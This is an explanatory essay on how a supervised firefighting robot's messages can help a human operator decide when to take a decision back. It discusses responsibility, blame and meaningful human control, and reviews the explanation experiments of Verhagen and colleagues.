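# Robot explanations that help a human operator intervene without shifting blame to the machine

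## Supervising a robot: explanations, intervention and responsibility

Robots that work in dangerous places have begun to make some decisions on their own while a human operator supervises them. The operator can overrule the robot, and so has to know when to do it. Designers try to help by adding explanations to the robot's messages. Researchers in robotics, psychology and philosophy disagree about which explanations help, and about whether they make people more likely to blame the robot when something goes wrong.

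For example, a robot searching a burning office building finds a critically injured victim. The air is hotter than the safe working limit for firefighters, and the building will stand for perhaps forty more minutes. Someone has to decide whether to send firefighters in for the victim.

The Rotterdam fire brigade already works with robots of this kind. The robots carry several cameras, laser ranging, sensors for heat and explosion danger, a fire hose and a protective water shield (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024, *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*). Firefighters mostly steer them by remote control and use the readings to locate the source of the fire, choose between extinguishing and evacuating, and decide whether to send people in. The robot in the scene is a more independent successor. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) simulated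 one with advice from the Rotterdam brigade for an experiment in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, and the scene takes its figures from their model.

### Who decides, and who can take the decision back

Engineers commonly distinguish three levels of human involvement, and the 2024 paper gives a firefighting example of each. With a human *in the loop*, the robot does nothing without informed approval, as when a firefighter steers it by remote control. With a human *off the loop*, the robot explores the building and makes even the moral decisions without an operator. A human *on the loop* monitors the robot and overrules it when necessary, such as by changing its route or taking over a decision that a person ought to make. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) add in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the supervisor on the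 loop learns of a decision before it takes effect and can still step in.

The scene belongs to this supervisory level. An intervention is the operator's act of overruling the robot or taking a decision back from it. The role is awkward because doing nothing counts as consent. The robot goes ahead unless the operator on the loop intervenes, whereas it would not act without input from an operator in the loop. Verhagen and colleagues list overload and underload among the drawbacks of this arrangement because either can make an operator miss a moral decision that the robot has taken.

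Their design tries to reduce the operator's load by dividing decisions according to moral sensitivity, meaning how much a decision affects people's welfare, rights or values. The robot predicts a score from 0 to 6 and passes the decision to the operator if the score is above a limit set by the designers. Otherwise it keeps the decision. The decision about the injured victim in the hot building scores about 4.5. With a limit of 3.5, the operator would get it automatically. With a limit of 5.0, as assumed here, the robot keeps it, and the operator has to notice that it may be a decision to take back.

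### Four versions of one message

What the operator does next may depend on what the screen shows. Here are four messages the robot could send at that moment.

| Kind of message | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Bare statement | Critically injured victim found. Options: send in firefighters, or keep them out. Moral sensitivity: 4.5 out of 6. The robot will make this decision. |
| Feature-contribution explanation | The same, plus: average sensitivity 2.3; time left before collapse +1.0; heat +1.0; distance between victim and fire +0.2; total 4.5. |
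| Reason explanation | The same, plus: the robot will keep firefighters out. Its goal is to save the victim without losing a firefighter, and it believes the heat is above the safe limit. |
| Consequence explanation | The same, plus: if firefighters go in, they may bring the victim out alive, but the heat may injure them. If they stay out, they are safe, but the victim may die. |

The operator learns from the bare statement who will decide, what the options are, and how sensitive the robot's model rates the matter, but not where the 4.5 came from.

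A feature-contribution explanation fills that gap by showing how much each input raised or lowered the estimate. For rescues like this one, the 2025 simulation computed sensitivity as

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where R is the number of minutes before collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With forty minutes left, too much heat and a distant fire, M is 6.47 − 2.00, or 4.47. A standard technique called SHAP then starts from an average prediction and works out how far each input moved it. (The average of 2.3 in the table is invented. It assumes a typical case with sixty minutes left and an even split on the other two inputs.)

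The operator can use this to check the readings. If the heat sensor has failed and the room is actually cool enough, the score should be about 2.6. But the operator does not learn whether the heat is a reason for or against sending anyone in, because the score measures how sensitive the decision is, not which option is better. Some entries may also puzzle an experienced firefighter. For example, a fire further from the victim raises the score slightly, and the display includes no explanation for this.

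A reason explanation gives the considerations that counted for the robot's choice, often worded as its goals and beliefs. Baum and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between normative reasons, which are facts that really do favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are considerations that someone acts on, whether or not they are true. They want explanations to give motivating reasons, because machines make mistakes and the operator needs to see them. If the screen shows excessive heat as the robot's reason and the operator knows that the crew has just put out the nearest fire, the operator has found the error. Baum and colleagues add that a machine's "reasons" need not imply awareness, since the word refers to information that played a certain role in producing the output. They consider a display of important features a good starting point for a reason explanation,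 but someone still has to extract the reason from it.

A consequence explanation describes the possible good and bad outcomes of each option. The operator learns what is at stake but almost nothing about how the robot works. For example, the fourth message would read the same if the robot had been about to send the firefighters in.

### Responsibility, accountability and blame

Suppose the operator leaves the decision with the robot, the firefighters stay out, and the victim dies. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean several things by "responsible".

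Someone is morally responsible for an outcome when others can fittingly praise or blame them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causal responsibility. A young child can cause an explosion, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect one, but neither is obviously blameworthy. Computer scientists similarly call a machine component responsible for a failure when the failure depended on how the component performed, which, as Baum and colleagues point out, is not a moral claim. An inquiry that traces a death to a faulty heat sensor has therefore identified a cause without establishing who, if anyone, is to blame.

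Accountability is the duty to answer to others for what happened and to bear the sanctions, though usage varies and some philosophers use the word to mean moral responsibility itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, having to justify one's conduct and being a fitting target of blame. On its account of oversight, the person in charge must first justify their conduct and becomes open to blame only if the justification fails. This order seems sensible for a robot's operator too, who may have had good reasons to let the robot's decision stand.

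Blame is a judgement that someone, or something, is at fault for a bad outcome. People can blame a robot whether or not it makes sense to, and most philosophers would say it does not. The dominant accounts reserve moral agency for beings with the powers of a normal adult human, which excludes small children, animals and computers. In practice, too, only a person can be held to account, because robots have no legal position, as Verhagen and colleagues note. When no person can appropriately be held responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. The victim's family would then have no one to blame, like people harmed by a natural disaster, even though other people built the robot and sent it in.

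### Three judgements that are easy to run together

Claims that explanations "shift blame" can refer to at least three separate judgments: how responsible the operator feels, how much the operator blames the robot, and how outsiders divide blame between the operator, the robot and perhaps the manufacturer. Outsiders, such as the family or a newspaper reader, know the outcome but were not at the operator's screen.

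An operator's sense of responsibility can fall without an equal rise in the responsibility they assign to the machine or its developer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone and then rate their own responsibility, the system's and the developer's in separate questions. People whom a support system had left with only one permitted action felt less responsible for a crash, but their ratings of the developer did not rise to compensate. Faas and colleagues conclude the same about the AI, though one of their tests found a difference in its ratings. A drop in felt responsibility is therefore weak evidence on its own that operators have started blaming the machine.

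Averaging responsibility ratings can also hide whether operators hold themselves or the robot responsible. In the 2025 firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues asked participants to rate how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and took the mean. As described, this measure gives the same score of 4 to an operator who answers 7 for themselves and 1 for the robot and to one who answers the reverse.

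### What a responsible operator must know and be able to do

These opinions don't settle whether the operator was actually responsible. Philosophers usually judge that by two conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what they did, which for an operator means they could have made a difference to the outcome. The epistemic condition requires that they knew, or could have known, what was at stake.

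The encyclopedia lists four things a person may need to be aware of. In this scene, the operator must be aware of the action itself, which includes realising that doing nothing leaves the decision with the robot. They must also grasp its moral significance, or at least the features that make it significant, such as a life in danger on either side. They must foresee the consequences, though philosophers disagree about how precisely. Some would require the thought that this victim may die of this delay, others only that someone may come to harm. On many accounts, they must also believe that they had an alternative, which here means taking the decision back. The consequence explanation covers most of this list directly. The reason explanation can reveal that the robot acted on a false belief, which affects what the operator is consenting to.

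The words "could have known" matter in this condition because most philosophers hold that ignorance is no excuse, or at least not a complete one, when it is the person's own fault. An operator who had time to read the message and ignored it cannot plead ignorance of the heat. An operator whose screen showed only the bare statement has a better case.

An explanation can do much less to satisfy the control condition. If the takeover button did not work, or the crew could not have reached the victim whatever the operator did, even a perfect explanation of the stakes would not have given the operator control over the outcome.

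### Meaningful human control

Both conditions are easiest to apply when one person performs one act. With a robot, designers, programmers, a fire commander and an operator all contribute to the act. Meaningful human control, a concept meant to address this problem, is control good enough that others can fairly hold a person responsible for what an autonomous system does. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. As *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) recounts, the usual response to worries about these weapons was to keep a person in or on the loop, but a person's presence guarantees little when the machine works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Lawyers still dispute what the term requires.

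The most influential philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They observe that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature and not the humidity. A system can appear to track the right thing when it doesn't. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background.

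The formula for the burning building shows how this can go wrong in a rescue. It has three inputs, so it would return the same 4.5 if the crew were exhausted after hours of work, or if the victim had only minutes to live. A commander would surely count both. The robot's rule does not track those reasons. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* applies the condition to the whole system, operators and interfaces included, and an operator who sees that the crew is exhausted and takes the decision back can supply what the rule lacks. (Tracking is no guarantee of good conduct, either. A system that faithfully carries out a commander's bad reasons satisfies it.)

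Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. If no one person understands both, there is a responsibility gap. For example, the programmers may know that the rule ignores exhaustion but assume that the operator will allow for it, while the operator accepts responsibility for the mission but trusts the score too much. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meeting this condition helps prevent accidents as well as identify who is to blame for them, because a person with both kinds of understanding is able and motivated to prevent them.

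Verhagen and colleagues report an argument that tracing alone should determine responsibility, because the tracking condition leaves it unclear whether a system should follow the reasons that actually motivate people or the reasons that are good.

A robot's explanations bear most directly on tracing, since they can give the operator the understanding that tracing requires. The 2025 paper therefore sets the design aim that explanations should raise the operator's moral awareness, by helping to meet the epistemic condition, without leading the operator to hold the machine accountable. Under this aim, operators should realise that the robot's behaviour traces back to them, and that they are in control and responsible for all outcomes. The 2024 paper adds that explanations should not bias the operator's decision.

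Responsibility for all outcomes is a lot to expect of an operator who may have had only seconds to react, and the operator could become a scapegoat. Helping the operator intervene can also conflict with the aim of not shifting blame to the robot. A message about the robot's goals and beliefs may alert the operator to danger in a building, but it may also make the robot look like a colleague who has already weighed that danger.

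## The case for explaining the robot's reasons

The most developed argument for showing people a machine's reasons starts from responsibility. Baum and colleagues argue that the person with the last word often cannot be morally responsible for a decision without knowing why the machine recommended it. They had a human in the loop in mind, such as a manager who hires staff with the help of ranking software. They expect the argument to carry over to many supervisors on the loop, though not to all. It runs roughly like this:

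1. When a machine's output can seriously wrong someone, there should be a person who is morally responsible for the decision.
2. Often the only person who can be responsible is one who sees that particular decision in time and can stop it.
3. That person is responsible only if they meet the epistemic condition.
4. If they disagree with the machine, they often cannot meet it without an explanation of the machine's output.
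5. Reason explanations do this job best.

### Why the designers are not enough

Baum and colleagues want a person to be responsible for the decision, partly because people who can expect blame have a motive to be careful. They also think anyone wronged by the decision should be able to demand an apology or amends. A critic could answer that the victim only needs someone who can give the reasons for the decision and regret it. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help, but think a victim of discrimination should also have someone to resent.

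The designers and the organisation that bought the machine are the obvious candidates for responsibility. They did not make the particular decision, so they could be responsible only indirectly, through an earlier fault such as careless testing. Baum and colleagues doubt that such a fault can always be found. Many people contribute to a complex machine, and even a well-tested one can go wrong when circumstances combine in a way nobody could foresee. The designers may even have built the best machine possible. A fire robot could be safer than any human commander and still, on rare occasions, leave behind a victim whom a crew could have saved.

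Baum and colleagues allow exceptions. They would accept the responsibility gap if a self-driving car has too little time to hand over a decision with an explanation and clearly drives better than people do. A fire robot's operator probably has more time than a driver, but perhaps not much more when several messages arrive together.

### A disagreement about April

Baum and colleagues invent a hiring case to show why the human needs an explanation. Herbert, a human resources manager, is choosing the top three applicants for a management job. He includes April, a Black woman, because of her work experience, her grades at Yale, a useful foreign language and time working abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. Software that ranks the applicants puts her in the top ten but outside the top three. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the software as reliable, though Herbert knows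 that such systems can have hidden bugs and biases.

Herbert may be right and the software wrong, perhaps because it is biased against Black women. Or the software may have picked up something he missed, such as a tendency for applicants with April's combination of strengths to leave quickly for better jobs, in which case those strengths together would count against her. Herbert cannot tell which is true from the ranking alone, so either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring badly, he would not know which choice would do so. He knows that he is keeping or rejecting April, but not whether he is wronging her or harming the company, which is what people would blame him for.

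Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes settle a disagreement with the software by going with whichever of them has the better track record. But the records may be equally good, and it is hard to measure success at finding the best applicant. Even if disagreements are rare, software that is useful only when it agrees with Herbert adds nothing to his judgement.

If Herbert knows the software's reasons, he can look for the source of the disagreement, which may be factual. If the software marked April down for having less relevant experience than the other applicants, he can reread the applications and check.

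The disagreement may instead be about what the facts count for. Baum and colleagues imagine that Herbert and the software both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the degree as a reason to hire April, and also as a reason against her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has low morals, agrees about the degree but sees the bribe as a sign of rich and useful connections. Once he sees how the software used the bribe, he can knowingly overrule the software or change his mind. If he were given only a counterfactual explanation, that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, he would not know whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April, or both.

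The fire robot's operator can use reasons in the same way. If the robot is about to keep the crew out because of the heat, but the operator would send them in, the operator can ask the crew at the door for their own reading. Even if the robot's reading is right, the operator can disagree about how much the heat should count and take the decision back, for example because they think the robot's water shield makes a short entry tolerable.

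Baum and colleagues probably claim too much when they conclude that Herbert is not directly responsible without an explanation. An operator given only the bare statement still knows that a life is at stake and that either they or the robot could be mistaken. It seems fair to hold them at least partly responsible for how they handle that risk. The argument is more convincing as a claim that people are more responsible when they can find out what they are disagreeing about.

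A reason may also not be enough when the stakes are high. Schmidt, who co-wrote the 2022 argument, suggests in the interview *Let’s Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025) that people find it harder to understand an output properly as the stakes rise. Her example is a judge considering lengthening a sentence because of a risk score. If she is right, a one-line reason might be enough for someone supervising a warehouse robot but not for a fire commander.

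### Reasons, causes and contributions

Suppose a corroded connector makes the robot's heat sensor read too high, and the robot keeps the crew out of a room that is actually cool enough. The corrosion caused the robot's behaviour but was not a reason for it. The robot's motivating reason, in Baum and colleagues' sense, was that the heat was above the safe limit. This was false, so it was not a normative reason. A technician will want to know the cause afterwards, but the operator needs the motivating reason during the rescue, because that is what they can check.

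A motivating reason can also rest on true beliefs and still not justify the action. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe a man, John, who gives blood to find out whether he has a disease, knowing that the blood service will test for it. This explains what he did, and his plan would work. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance he should not have donated.

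A feature-contribution explanation gives neither kind of reason directly. SHAP, the technique behind the message in the burning building, comes from a method for dividing a joint gain or bill. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with a shared taxi. If Alice orders the car, it costs $10, and including Bob adds $10. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and including Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob a share of (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50. These shares don't show why the two went out or whether they should have, and SHAP has the same limitation because it divides a prediction among its inputs in a similar way.

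A list of contributions leaves open which option an input favours, and it can also hide the role the input played. If "Yale" had a contribution near zero, Herbert could not tell whether the software ignores universities or the bribe had cancelled out the degree. According to the essay *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, such scores help people only indirectly, by letting them make better use of information they already have. The probability that the prediction is correct would inform them directly.

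Baum and colleagues give an example of how someone might extract a reason from such a display. LIME, a technique similar to SHAP, might highlight the neck in a photograph that software has labelled "giraffe". A viewer could then infer that the software applied the label because the picture shows an animal with a long neck.

Babic and colleagues are more pessimistic. LIME explains a complicated model by fitting a simple linear one to a single case, and that fit may not hold for other cases. Two people whom the same model refuses a loan may therefore get explanations with different weights. Babic and colleagues call this rationalisation. They argue that it does not reveal what produced the model's decision, and that it does not provide a good normative reason either, because the technique does not reliably track moral considerations. The first objection is weak for the fire robot's sensitivity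 score, which comes from a linear formula that SHAP can divide exactly among its inputs. It would matter much more for a robot that chose its actions with a large neural network.

### Can a machine have reasons at all?

Baum and colleagues use "reason" in a thin sense that does not require awareness, and they use "reasoning" just as thinly. A machine reasons, in their sense, if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information. Where its workings are too complicated to follow, they suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations in similar cases and taking the reasons from that model. They add that the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify much messier processes.

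Schmidt, Baum and colleagues later defended the idea directly in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. The 2022 paper suggests how a system's success might be connected to its reasons. If a machine gives good recommendations across a wide range of situations, this is not luck, so the machine must be responding to facts that really favour them.

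Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that current explanation methods fit neither of the main families of views about reason explanations. On the first view, reasons are causes or dispositions in the agent, and Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's inner states could amount to treating something as favouring an action. On the second, a reason explanation interprets the agent and shows its decision in a positive light from its own point of view. That requires an agent with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff thinks opaque models lack. He would call these methods' outputs causal explanations instead.

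Graff goes further in his thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), arguing that neither current AI systems nor any in the foreseeable future have moral reasons, because they do not share the human "form of life", an idea he takes from Wittgenstein. He still thinks machines might respond well to morally important features in limited domains. Writing outside the AI debate, Freitag argues in *Reasons and ‘because’* that a person's reason is a mental state, such as a belief, and not the fact believed. If so, a robot without beliefs has no reasons, however well it processes information.

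Other researchers require less. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a weak responsiveness to reasons is enough, and that current language models arguably show some already, since they have to track what their users want. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention mathematically, in terms of the reasons for which an agent chooses, and use the definition to infer the intentions of language models and other AI agents from their behaviour. This makes some claims about a machine's reasons testable. But Graff could accept every such result and still deny that a pattern in behaviour amounts to treating something as a reason.

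*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that once people state a reason, they tend to hold themselves to it, which AI explanation systems do not do. This answers some defenders of reason-giving AI, who argue that human decisions are opaque too, since people often make up their reasons afterwards. Holding oneself to a stated reason is another difference between people and machines, and it may matter more to an operator. If a fire commander says a room is too hot to enter, colleagues can expect the commander to reconsider once it cools. An operator can expect this of a robot only if its designers have tied the message to the rule the robot follows.

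Even Schmidt does not think that having reasons makes a machine an agent like a person. In the interview, she says that current AI systems plausibly lack a person's power to either do something or refrain at a given moment, such as taking the apple juice from an open fridge or leaving it. Someone can therefore hold that a robot has reasons and still deny that it is a fitting target of blame.

For the operator, much of this dispute is about wording. A display might read "Rule: no entry above the heat limit. Reading: above the limit." Baum and colleagues could call this a reason explanation and Graff a causal one, but the operator could use it to catch a faulty reading either way. Adding "the robot believes" or "its goal is" gives little more information about the decision, and Graff warns that talk of reasons can create false expectations and lead users to rely on a machine too much.

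### Could the operator do without the robot's reasons?

Babic and colleagues would ask for a justification rather than the machine's reasons. An appeal court normally considers whether a ruling is sound, not what actually motivated the judge, and patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. On this view, people should judge a system by whether its harms and benefits are morally acceptable, and must do that moral reasoning themselves. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also distinguish how an outcome came about from why it is right, and note that current explanation tools were not designed to address the second question.

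One of Babic and colleagues' main examples is a policy for allocating donated organs. Justification suits that kind of policy better than it suits a rescue in progress. A fire brigade can debate its policy for months, but the operator has to decide one case in minutes and may lack information the robot has.

Still, this is a serious challenge to Baum and colleagues. If the operator only lacks a fact, the robot could display the temperature without its own conclusion. The operator would then judge the rescue on its merits. Explaining the robot's reason also shows the operator which facts the robot relied on and how it used them. This is most useful when the operator suspects a mistake or has too many readings to go through.

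*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It emphasizes people's ability to explain the decision. They can do this even with an opaque system, as long as it supports their thinking and does not reduce them to checking its outputs. An operator on the loop does little except check outputs, so this argument is an objection to the role itself, regardless of what the screen shows.

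### Reasons for and against

A message that contains only the robot's motivating reasons supports the robot's choice, but an operator deciding whether to intervene also needs the reasons against it. A good reason can even make the missing ones harder to notice. An operator who reads "The heat is above the safe limit", which is true and sensible, may never ask how long the victim can wait.

This worry has some basis. In an interview (Speith and Steffen 2025), Speith, who also co-wrote the 2022 argument, mentions studies in which merely providing explanations increased people's trust in a system, even when they gave no real insight into how it worked. If an empty explanation can do this, a plausible one-sentence reason presumably could too. Experiments with operators are needed to determine whether such a reason stops them from intervening when they should.

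The remedy is already in the 2022 paper. Baum and colleagues want the explanation to include the reasons against the recommendation as well as those for it, how strong each one is, and anything that weakens or cancels it. The fire robot's message might then read:

> The robot will keep firefighters out because the heat is above the safe limit. This is a strong reason, though the water shield weakens it slightly. There are two reasons to let them in: the victim is critically injured (strong), and the building should stand for forty more minutes (moderate).

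An operator who thinks the water shield is more reliable than the robot estimated can see exactly where they disagree. The operator can also see that the robot considered the victim's injuries and still decided against a rescue, which a one-sided message would have left unclear.

But the message is longer, and Baum and colleagues admit that too much information distracts people and takes up their time. They suggest showing only the most relevant considerations at first, with their roles marked, and giving the rest on request. They leave the questions of how many reasons to show and in what form to further research. The short version could become one-sided again, because the considerations that weighed most will often be the ones that favored the robot's chosen action. A designer could prevent this by always including the strongest reason against that action.

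The robot must also have weighed the reasons it gives for and against its decision. If it follows a fixed rule that nobody enters above the heat limit, it has weighed nothing against that rule, and any opposing reasons it gave would be made up. The honest explanation would then be that only the heat counted. This may be the most useful thing the operator could learn, because it means the victim's condition played no part in the decision. The operator also has to add any considerations on which the robot has no data, such as the crew's exhaustion.

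## The case for explaining consequences

An operator may be able to step in without knowing how the robot reasons. If the screen shows that the victim may die if the crew stays out, and that firefighters may be hurt if they go in, the operator may see that a person should make the choice. Verhagen and colleagues recommend consequence explanations for this purpose. They expected these explanations to raise people's moral awareness because they fit closely with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best outcomes for everyone affected. They also expected other messages to make people trust the robot too much. Feature contributions could make people overestimate what the robot can do, and people given only a bare statement might not understand the robot well enough to doubt it.

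Their 2025 experiment is the main evidence for this view, but it compared consequence explanations only with feature contributions and with a bare statement. It did not test reason explanations, so it can't show whether Baum and colleagues' message, with reasons for and against, would have worked as well. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, mentions both reasons and consequences as ways to help an operator take back a decision.

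### The simulated fire

Verhagen and colleagues recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts. Each person supervised two simulated robots, called Brutus and Titus, in two burning office buildings. One robot passed most decisions to the participant and the other kept most of them. Each participant got the same type of explanation from both robots, which works out to 24 people per type. The researchers varied the order of the buildings and robots and registered their hypotheses in advance.

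Each building was a flat grid of 14 offices with fires and victims in them. It would collapse after 150 minutes of game time, or 15 real minutes, and the participant had to get everyone out before then. Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire first or evacuate first, when the robot found mildly injured victims in a burning office
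- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

Participants could take back any decision the robot had kept, and could also hand the robot a decision it had passed to them.

The messages followed the pattern of those from the burning building, but the feature contributions and the consequences came as pictures. The researchers made the two kinds of picture look as similar as possible. This was a sensible precaution, because format may matter by itself. Pietroianu (2024), in *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, gave 40 people the same feature contributions as either a bar chart or text, and the text group trusted the robot more on average. (That group also had more education and was more inclined to trust technology in general, so the format may not have been the cause.)

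According to Verhagen and colleagues, the message did not say which option the robot would choose. Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, gives the wording from a closely related version of the simulation. When the robot kept a rescue decision, it announced "I will make this decision", gave the low score as the reason, and reminded the participant that they could take the decision back. When it passed the decision on, it wrote "Please make this decision" and added that the participant could take as much time as they needed. Participants were therefore judging who should decide, not whether the robot was about to make a mistake. A mistake was probably not coming, since both robots used fixed rules to follow firefighting guidelines.

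### How the robot scored moral sensitivity

The robots needed a way to predict how morally sensitive each decision was. Experts from the Rotterdam brigade first named the four features they considered most important for each kind of decision. Verhagen and colleagues then described two versions of each decision to 54 people, who rated them from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive). The survey also asked what would have to change for the rating to be much higher or lower. Most of the resulting 1,153 data points presumably came from these imagined changes, since 54 people rating eight versions gives 432 ratings.

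The researchers fitted a separate linear formula to each of the four kinds of decision. The rescue formula is the one from the burning building. It adds half a point to the score for every ten minutes less before collapse, and 1.91 points for heat above the safety limit. The other three use features such as the number of victims, the speed of the smoke and whether anyone has found the source of the fire.

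The same 54 people also rated how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision, from −3 to +3. Their comfort fell as sensitivity rose, and the fitted line turned negative at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers treated 4.2 as the appropriate limit and set the two robots' limits at 3.5 and 5.0 because these numbers are about equally far from 4.2 and easy to work with.

Here is what the formulas give for some situations that could come up in the simulation.

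| Decision | Situation | Score | Limit 3.5 | Limit 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep searching or fight the fire | Several victims, source unknown, 130 minutes left | 5.67 | Operator decides | Operator decides |
| Keep searching or fight the fire | Number of victims unknown, source unknown, 130 minutes left | 4.76 | Operator decides | Robot decides |
| Extinguish or evacuate first | One victim, fast smoke, source unknown | 4.24 | Operator decides | Robot decides |
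| Extinguish or evacuate first | One victim, fast smoke, source known | 2.51 | Robot decides | Robot decides |
| Send firefighters to find the source | Several victims, heat close to the limit, 120 minutes left | 4.44 | Operator decides | Robot decides |
| Send firefighters to rescue a victim | Heat above the limit, fire far from the victim, 40 minutes left | 4.47 | Operator decides | Robot decides |

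Over the whole experiment, the robot with the lower limit passed 71% of decisions to the participant, and the other passed on 19%.

Some of the weights look odd. When the robot chooses between extinguishing and evacuating, an extra victim adds only 0.31 to the score, while not knowing the source of the fire adds 1.73. The decision to send firefighters to find the source scores half a point lower with several people in the building than with one. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the models simplify real firefighting. They wanted reasonable models that were easy to interpret, so they could vary the robot's autonomy and generate explanations. The models seem good enough for that, but a fire brigade would probably want to correct them before use.

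### One rescue, two robots

The last row of the table is the rescue from the burning building. Either robot could add feature contributions to its message. For a linear formula whose inputs vary independently, SHAP multiplies each input's weight by the difference between its current value and its average. With the same invented averages as before (sixty minutes left and an even split on heat and distance), the average score is 2.275 and the contributions are:

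- time left: −0.050 × (40 − 60) = +1.00
- heat: −1.91 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.955
- distance: −0.48 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.24

These add up to 4.47. Suppose nobody acts and another twelve minutes pass. The two kinds of message would then change as follows.

| | 40 minutes left | 28 minutes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 4.47 | 5.07 |
| Robot with limit 3.5 | Asks the operator to decide | Asks the operator to decide |
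| Robot with limit 5.0 | Keeps the decision | Asks the operator to decide |
| Feature contributions | Average 2.3, time +1.0, heat +1.0, distance +0.2 | Average 2.3, time +1.6, heat +1.0, distance +0.2 |
| Consequences | Going in may save the victim but injure firefighters. Staying out protects them, but the victim may die. | The same |

The feature contributions show the operator that time is running out, and the consequences show what could happen to whom. Neither gives the victim's chance of survival, which the operator would probably most like to know.

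The formula also shows when the more autonomous robot most needs watching. In a rescue with too much heat and a distant fire, the score passes the comfort limit of 4.2 with about 45 minutes left and passes 5.0 with about 29 minutes left. In between, the robot keeps a decision that the people surveyed would have been uncomfortable leaving to it. This period lasts just over a minute and a half of real time in the simulation.

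### People took back more decisions

Verhagen and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the robot's allocations that a participant left alone. They ranked all 144 scores, two for each participant, from lowest to highest. If the explanations had made no difference, each group's average rank would have been about 72.5. The group that received consequence explanations averaged 59.0, against 78.1 for feature contributions and 80.3 for the bare statement. The consequence group differed significantly from both other groups. Feature contributions made almost no difference compared with the bare statement.

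The lower agreement came from participants taking decisions back. People who read about consequences did this more often than would be expected if the explanations had no effect, and people given the bare statement did it less often.

The overall association between the type of explanation and what people did was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. This figure may understate the effect, because it implies about 1,900 decisions, which seem to include the many that the robot had already passed to the participant and that nobody could take back. But the significance test (p < 0.0001) treats those decisions as independent, although only 72 people made them and one participant could account for many interventions. The comparison of ranks avoids this problem by using one score per participant and robot, and its result is much weaker (p < 0.05).

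The effect also seemed to grow with moral sensitivity. When the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity score above 4.1, people with consequence explanations became more likely to take it back, while the other two groups stayed about the same. Designers would want an explanation that helps most with sensitive decisions, but this pattern comes from inspecting a chart in which some points represent as few as 12 decisions, and Verhagen and colleagues did not report a formal test of it. They did test whether the effect of explanations on agreement depended on the robot's autonomy, and found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.22).

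Even so, people rarely intervened where the researchers thought they should. On average, participants took back only 27% of the decisions between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous robot had kept. This is in effect the hit rate that Verhagen and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines all three explanation groups and varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people struggled to act on the responsibility they had assumed. Participants may also have seen no need to intervene, since those who explained in interviews why they had left decisions alone mostly called the robot competent, predictable and ethical.

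### Trust and control did not change

The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the robot's abilities or morals, or on how much people said they agreed with its allocations. People who read about consequences overruled the robot more often but did not report agreeing with it less. With 24 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust or agreement.

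Pandeva gave half of her 40 participants a general rule about when the score tends to pass the limit, and gave the other half explanations of the particular case, often with feature contributions. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction, which fits the weak result for feature contributions in the 2025 experiment. People may not care much how the robot arrived at a sensitivity score.

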